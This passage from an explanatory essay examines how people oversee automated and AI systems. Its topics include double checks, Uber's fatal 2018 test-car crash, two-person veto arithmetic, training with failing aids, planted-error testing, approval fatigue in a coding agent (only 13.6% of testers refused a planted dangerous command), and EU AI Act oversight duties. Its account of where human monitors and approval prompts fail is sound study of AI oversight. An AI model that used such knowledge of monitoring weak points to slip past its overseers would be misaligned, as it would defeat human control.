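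McMullan, Aryal and colleagues (2025), in *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task*, had 198 people work in pairs to look for misrouted trains. Pairs who worked independently identified the trains more accurately than pairs who worked together. The experiment compared two kinds of pair, so it does not show whether either is better than one person.

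Hospitals have used double checks for years, especially for high-risk drugs. Koyama, Maddox and colleagues reviewed the research in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* and found it unclear whether the practice reduced errors. One difficulty is that "double check" can mean different things. Human Reliability's *Checking, checks, second checks, double checks and independent checks* (2024) distinguishes an independent check from a primed one, in which the second person already knows the first person's answer. A nurse who holds up a syringe and asks "That's five millilitres, isn't it?" is requesting a primed check. In an independent check, the second nurse would work out the dose from the prescription before seeing the syringe.

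A primed check is quicker and can still catch a gross error, but it is vulnerable to the same anchoring that drew the pathologists toward an AI system's estimates.

### Uber's second operator

People who run and investigate dangerous systems tend to rate second checks more highly than the results of these experiments would suggest. Sumwalt, Thomas and Dismukes argue in *Enhancing Flight-crew Monitoring Skills Can Increase Flight Safety* (2002) that pilots who monitor and cross-check each other can be the last line of defence. A fatal crash in 2018 led American investigators to a similar view of self-driving test cars.

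On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's automated driving system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. At 1.2 seconds before impact, it determined that a collision was imminent, but Uber had designed it to leave any emergency braking at that point to the operator in the driver's seat. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about one second before impact.

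Until the previous autumn, Uber had put two people in each test car. One sat behind the wheel and watched the road, while the other used a laptop to follow the car's path and note anything unusual. Uber then simplified the note-taking with a tablet and gave both jobs to the driver, which allowed the company to run more cars.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also concluded that by removing the second operator, Uber had taken away a layer of protection and given the remaining operator more to do. Uber also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever the automated system was driving. In Volvo's simulations, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

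The operator's behaviour fits the test for over-trust. She had a clear view of the pedestrian, and an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. She had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself, and the NTSB called her long distraction a typical effect of complacency. But the video recorded only where she looked, not what she believed about the car, and someone who watches television at work may simply be neglecting a dull job.

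A second operator might not have spotted the pedestrian in time to save her, because that person's job also involved looking at a screen and a shouted warning would have used up some of the two to four seconds. A colleague in the next seat would more plausibly have discouraged the driver from watching a show. The NTSB describes the second operator both as someone who could detect a hazard and as a reminder of the driver's responsibilities. However, its report does not compare the safety records of cars with one and two operators, so the conclusion rests on reasoning about a single crash.

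That reasoning is compatible with the loafing experiments. The partition in Berlin hid the partners from each other, and only their joint result counted, whereas two people in a car can see what each other is doing. A camera can provide some of the same accountability if somebody watches the recordings. Uber had a camera facing the driver, but its supervisors rarely reviewed the video. Over about ten months they identified 18 operators who had broken the phone ban. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash.

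When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second person back in the car and made watching the road part of that person's job. It also installed a camera system that sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. The NTSB thought the two changes began to address the problem, but Uber introduced them at the same time, so nobody can tell how much each contributed.

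### What the second person needs

A second supervisor is most likely to add protection if that person has separate information, separate duties, personal accountability and the authority to stop the machine.

Of these, only separate information helps when the display is wrong. In the earlier example, where 5% of faults never appeared on the screen, two people watching it missed 5.2% of all faults. If the second person instead reads an independent instrument that shows every fault, but misses 10% of them through inattention, the pair misses about 1%. The second person should also reach a conclusion before hearing the first person's. The EU's two-person verification rule for certain biometric identifications likewise requires separate checks.

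A second person can't watch properly if other duties keep them busy at the critical moment. On the Turkish flight that crashed near Amsterdam, the safety pilot was passing messages to the cabin crew, and some American nuclear plants gave their shift technical advisor a second job. Managers can also separate duties too much. If one operator watches the left half of a panel and the other watches the right, neither can leave the work to the other, but each fault again has only one person looking for it. It is better for both people to look for the same dangerous faults in different ways, one by following the automation's reports and the other by reading the raw data.

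The experiments suggest holding each person accountable by recording what they do and showing them the results. If an organisation only counts clicks, operators may open every reading without taking any of them in. Bainbridge saw the same weakness in written logs. Bunn proposed using mock attacks to test how well guard forces of different sizes perform. A plant could similarly insert known faults into a simulator, or into a display where this is safe, and count how many each person finds.

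Even an excellent second observer adds little if nobody listens. Suppose the first person misses 10% of faults and the second notices 90% of those, but half of the second person's warnings go unheard or ignored. The pair then fails to stop 0.1 × (1 − 0.45) = 5.5% of faults, the same share as if every warning were heeded but the two people's misses had a correlation of 0.5. Training in forceful backup, which the Navy found lacking on the Gettysburg, is meant to get more of those warnings heeded. An organisation can also give the second person a switch to intervene directly.

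A switch that lets either of two people stop a machine also leads to more wrongful stops. If each person fails to stop 10% of dangerous actions and wrongly stops 5% of safe ones, and their errors are independent, then together they fail to stop 1% of dangerous actions and wrongly stop 9.75% of safe ones.

| Rule | Dangerous actions that go ahead | Safe actions stopped by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| One person decides | 10% | 5% |
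| Either of two people can stop the action | 1% | 9.75% |
| Both people must agree to stop it | 19% | 0.25% |

A second supervisor nearly doubles the number of dangerous actions that go ahead if both people must agree before anyone can intervene, but reduces it if either person can veto an action. The two-key system that Soviet plants adopted after Chernobyl is a veto system because it lets either keyholder prevent a bypass of the emergency protection. The rule that at least two people must be present whenever anyone handles a nuclear weapon works the same way, and Bunn cites it as a protection against a single traitor.

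A veto suits a test car on a quiet street, where a needless stop does little harm. It is harder to justify on a warship under attack, because a crew that wrongly holds its fire may lose the ship. A navy might instead let anyone on watch demand one specific cross-check, such as a fresh IFF query, if there is time.

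## Training, displays, enforced checks and legal duties

A second supervisor costs a salary and may make the same mistake as the first, so organisations also try to improve each supervisor's checking by changing training, displays or procedures. The EU has written some of these remedies into law, but the duties do not apply yet.

### Training with a machine that fails

Instructors can tell operators that a machine sometimes fails or let them see it fail. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey found in 2008 that trainees who had experienced failures checked a diagnostic aid more thoroughly afterwards. A companion experiment by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, suggests the benefit is narrow.

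In that experiment, 23 engineering students supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and listed the repairs. The experimenters warned everyone that the aid could fail. For about half of the students, it also missed two of the ten faults during training.

In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed one. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% overlooked this fault, compared with 18% of those who had seen misses in training. By the second miss the gap had almost closed, at 22% against 18%, presumably because the students who had only been warned had learned from the first miss that the aid could fail.

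The aid then gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Missed alarms had taught students to watch the equipment between alarms, but not to doubt a diagnosis. According to Bahner and colleagues, wrong diagnoses in training had made people in an earlier study check diagnoses more, but had not made them more watchful between alarms. A course therefore has to include each important type of failure, but instructors may not know them all.

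In *Misuse of automation* (2010), Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey gave 88 students a similar task and warned all of them to cross-check every diagnosis. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session, nine of the 44 students who had never seen it err followed it, compared with two of the 44 who had seen it err at the start. Five of these 11 students had opened every reading they needed to discover the mistake, but four of the five seem to have taken in little of what they saw. A procedure that forces people to open the raw data would not have helped these five.

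*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that automation bias ["cannot be prevented by training or instructions"](#). These results are consistent with that conclusion if "prevented" means "eliminated". Experiencing a failure cut some errors by more than three-quarters, whereas Skitka's lesson about omission and commission errors cut commission errors by at most a third.

This kind of training takes simulator time and instructors. It also lowers trust in a machine that is usually right, which could lead operators to override it when they shouldn't. The effect may also fade. Students who had seen an early failure kept checking more for the whole two-hour session, but operators may work for years before they see a real failure.

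### Handing the task back

Operators can also take over the automated task at intervals. This keeps a skill in use, as manual flying does for pilots, and may restore attention. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested this with much the same simulated flight as Parasuraman's 1993 experiment, in which automation monitored the engines. Halfway through three 30-minute sessions, everyone in one group had to monitor the engines themselves for ten minutes. In another group, only those who had been monitoring the automation poorly had to do so. Both arrangements improved monitoring.

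Handing the task back to operators added ten minutes of manual work in an hour and a half. Handing it only to poor monitors saves some of that work, but the organisation must then measure how well each person monitors. A task that comes back when the operator is already busy adds to their workload when they are least able to take it on, and an operator who loses track of whether they or the automation is doing the task will make a mode error. The method does not work for tasks that people cannot do by hand, such as intercepting a ballistic missile.

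### Showing more than the answer

A display can show the machine's conclusion alongside the raw data, the state of the sensors, and how certain the conclusion is. On the Gettysburg, the previous watch had not passed on that the IFF equipment was failing, and a notice on the display would have alerted the new watch. The Navy's TADMUS display, which listed evidence for and against a threat, helped officers in simulated encounters.

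In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, recommends confidence scores for automated decisions. These scores let people choose which decisions to check. Suppose a system marks 900 of 1,000 decisions "high confidence" and 100 "low confidence", and 1% of the high-confidence decisions and 20% of the low-confidence ones are wrong. A reviewer who checks only the 100 low-confidence decisions can find 20 of the 29 errors with a tenth of the work of checking them all.

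Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025, *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to review an AI system's marking of 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

But the other nine errors in the example now have a label that discourages people from looking at them. The scores also have to be accurate, and the EDPS warns that automated systems often cannot assess the limits of their own competence. A system using an outdated database could identify a school as a military building with high confidence.

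Explanations of the machine's reasoning have helped less than their supporters hoped. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) cites a randomised study of clinicians in 13 US states. Accurate AI advice raised their diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while systematically biased advice lowered it by 11.3 points. Adding an explanation to the biased advice did not significantly reduce the loss, which was still 9.1 points. An explanation comes from the same machine as the answer, so it is a poor substitute for independent data.

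### Judging before seeing the advice

Someone who has to record a judgement before seeing the machine's answer cannot simply adopt that answer. The rail experiment by McMullan and colleagues gives this some indirect support, because pairs who checked independently did better than pairs who worked together.

People who answer before seeing an AI's advice may still give up a correct answer, as some of the pathologists and West Point cadets did. Neither experiment had a comparison group that saw the advice first, so they don't show how much worse people would have done that way. The procedure does leave a record, so a manager can find and investigate the cases where the person and the machine disagreed.

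The main drawback of requiring people to make a full judgement before seeing the AI's conclusion is that they do the work the AI was supposed to save them. Suppose a review takes ten hours by hand and four with AI, and comparing two separate conclusions takes another hour. Requiring a full judgement first for every review raises the average from four hours to eleven. Requiring it only for the most important 5% of reviews raises the average to about 4.4 hours.

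Stein proposes this kind of targeting, but if the organisation selects cases from the AI's own findings, it will leave out any problem the AI did not report. Catching omission errors requires people to review some of the material from scratch, including material in which the AI found nothing wrong.

### Planted errors

Airport screeners look for weapons they almost never see. To keep them looking, software inserts an image of a gun or knife into the X-ray of a real bag, then shows the screener whether they caught it.

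Planting errors changes the incentive to check. If a machine makes one real error in 10,000 cases, a diligent reviewer finds almost nothing. With a planted error in every 100 cases, the same reviewer finds something about a hundred times as often. A reviewer who misses a planted error learns of it at once, without anybody getting hurt.

Planting errors also makes it possible to measure how well reviewers check. A reviewer who catches 40 of 50 planted errors is probably catching between two-thirds and nine-tenths of errors of that kind. If real errors occur once in 10,000 cases, it would take about half a million cases to collect 50 of them, and nobody would know about the ones that everyone missed.

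The figure is reliable only if the planted errors resemble real ones. Reviewers may learn to recognise planted errors, and they may score well on familiar faults while missing new types. Each planted error takes time to deal with, and the organisation must be sure to remove it before it does harm. Operators could also mistake a real alarm for a test. On a warship's live display, a crew might hesitate over a real missile or fire at a planted one, so a navy would have to confine the method to exercises.

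### Approval prompts that become routine

Software agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer, often ask the user to approve each command before running it. This is management by consent, and it can produce hundreds of requests a day. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which users of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, stop paying close attention to what they approve.

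Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. The company takes this as a sign that many click without reading, but the rate alone is not enough to establish that. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who refuses only that command approves 99.9%, and someone who never reads anything approves 100%. Users who approve 97% refuse about 30 commands in 1,000, mostly for reasons other than danger, and it is impossible to tell from the rate whether the dangerous command was among them.

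Planted errors can reveal automation bias. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic AI checker blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

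The testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose, so real users may be more careful. Testers who reached a fiftieth request may also have been the faster clickers, which would exaggerate the decline. Anthropic also published the figures to explain why it was replacing most approval requests with the automatic checker, which became the default for many users in August 2026. Still, a catch rate of 13.6% is so low that the prompts would be a weak safeguard even after a large correction.

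Testers also added little to the checker. They refused only six of the 116 commands that it let through (5%), well below their refusal rate for all commands. They tended to miss the same commands as the checker, so requiring both to approve would still have let 110 through.

Frequent approval requests also lead people to turn them off. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of the command-line version had written standing rules that approved some commands automatically, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skipped the requests altogether.

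Asking users for approval less often may work better. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting a task. Many may do so because they prefer a different approach, but they are evidently reading the plans. An automatic checker could also pick out the commands that need a person's attention. If it flagged 89% of dangerous commands and 1% of safe ones, and one command in 1,000 were dangerous, about 8% of the flagged commands would be dangerous. Users would then have much better reason to read each request, but they may stop worrying about unflagged commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

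### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, places special duties on "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, credit assessment and policing. It does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it would not have applied to Patriot or Maven.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures that suit the risk and the system's autonomy. As far as is appropriate, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure. The ability to halt a system is most useful where a safe state is easy to reach.

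The article also names automation bias. Companies must supply the system in a way that enables its overseers "to remain aware" of a possible tendency to rely on it automatically or too much.

A stricter rule covers remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. But two people who compare the same blurred photographs may make the same mistake. EU or national law can also waive the rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do great harm, if lawmakers consider the requirement disproportionate.

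None of these duties applied yet in December 2026. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including biometric identification, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027, as National Law Review and the Slovenian regulator AKOS report. For AI built into products such as medical devices and machinery, the date moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites delays in preparing technical standards and national supervision.

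A related duty already applies, but the amendment weakened it. Organisations that supply or use AI previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about it, whereas now they must take measures to help staff develop that knowledge.

### Is awareness enough?

Critics object that the law requires awareness of automation bias even though awareness does little to prevent it. The experiments support this objection, since warnings did not protect the airline pilots who faced a false fire alarm or most of the students who were given only a warning. The duty to enable awareness falls on the company that supplies the system, but the organisation that uses it controls workload and staffing, which strongly affect how much people check.

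Awareness is only one of Article 14's requirements. The article also requires a design that people can oversee effectively, and the law firm DLA Piper notes that Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with suitable competence, training and authority. On this reading, a company that only prints a warning in the manual has not complied.

The reply is right about the text, but much depends on how "effectively" is interpreted. Article 14 doesn't set a share of errors that overseers must catch, and it has no equivalent of the minimum time for operator action that protects nuclear operators from having to respond within seconds. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) suggest judging oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. They warn that bad arrangements create an illusion of control, in which people are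 responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

Formal authority to overrule a machine may not be enough either. The EDPS points out that people may hesitate to use it for fear of the consequences if the machine turns out to be right. An organisation that wants people to use that authority has to tolerate some mistaken overrides.

### A proposal for nuclear safety reviews

Adam Stein of the Breakthrough Institute, an American research organisation, has proposed combining several of these remedies in the review of nuclear safety documents. Regulators could use AI to summarise a licence application and check it against the rules. They have months for a review, so time pressure is less of a problem than on a warship, but Stein expects reviewers to get used to a reliable tool and gradually lose the skill to work without it.

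Under the proposal, a qualified reviewer would assess the questions most important to safety before seeing the AI's conclusions. The AI's output would include its assumptions and uncertainty and link each finding to its supporting documents. Staff would do some reviews without AI to stay in practice, and a named person would be accountable for each judgement. Managers would track how often reviewers accept the AI's findings and insert errors to see how many the reviewers catch.

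Stein thinks a fall in the number of changes reviewers make could be an early sign of automation bias. It could equally mean that the AI has improved, and the 97% approval rate is ambiguous in the same way. The planted errors are a better guide, because a reviewer should catch them however good the AI becomes.

Nobody has yet tested the package, and regulators still make little use of AI for this work. The most likely obstacle is pressure to finish reviews quickly. A regulator that adopts AI to shorten its reviews will be tempted to cut the independent assessments and manual exercises first, because they take the most time and don't change the result when the AI is right.
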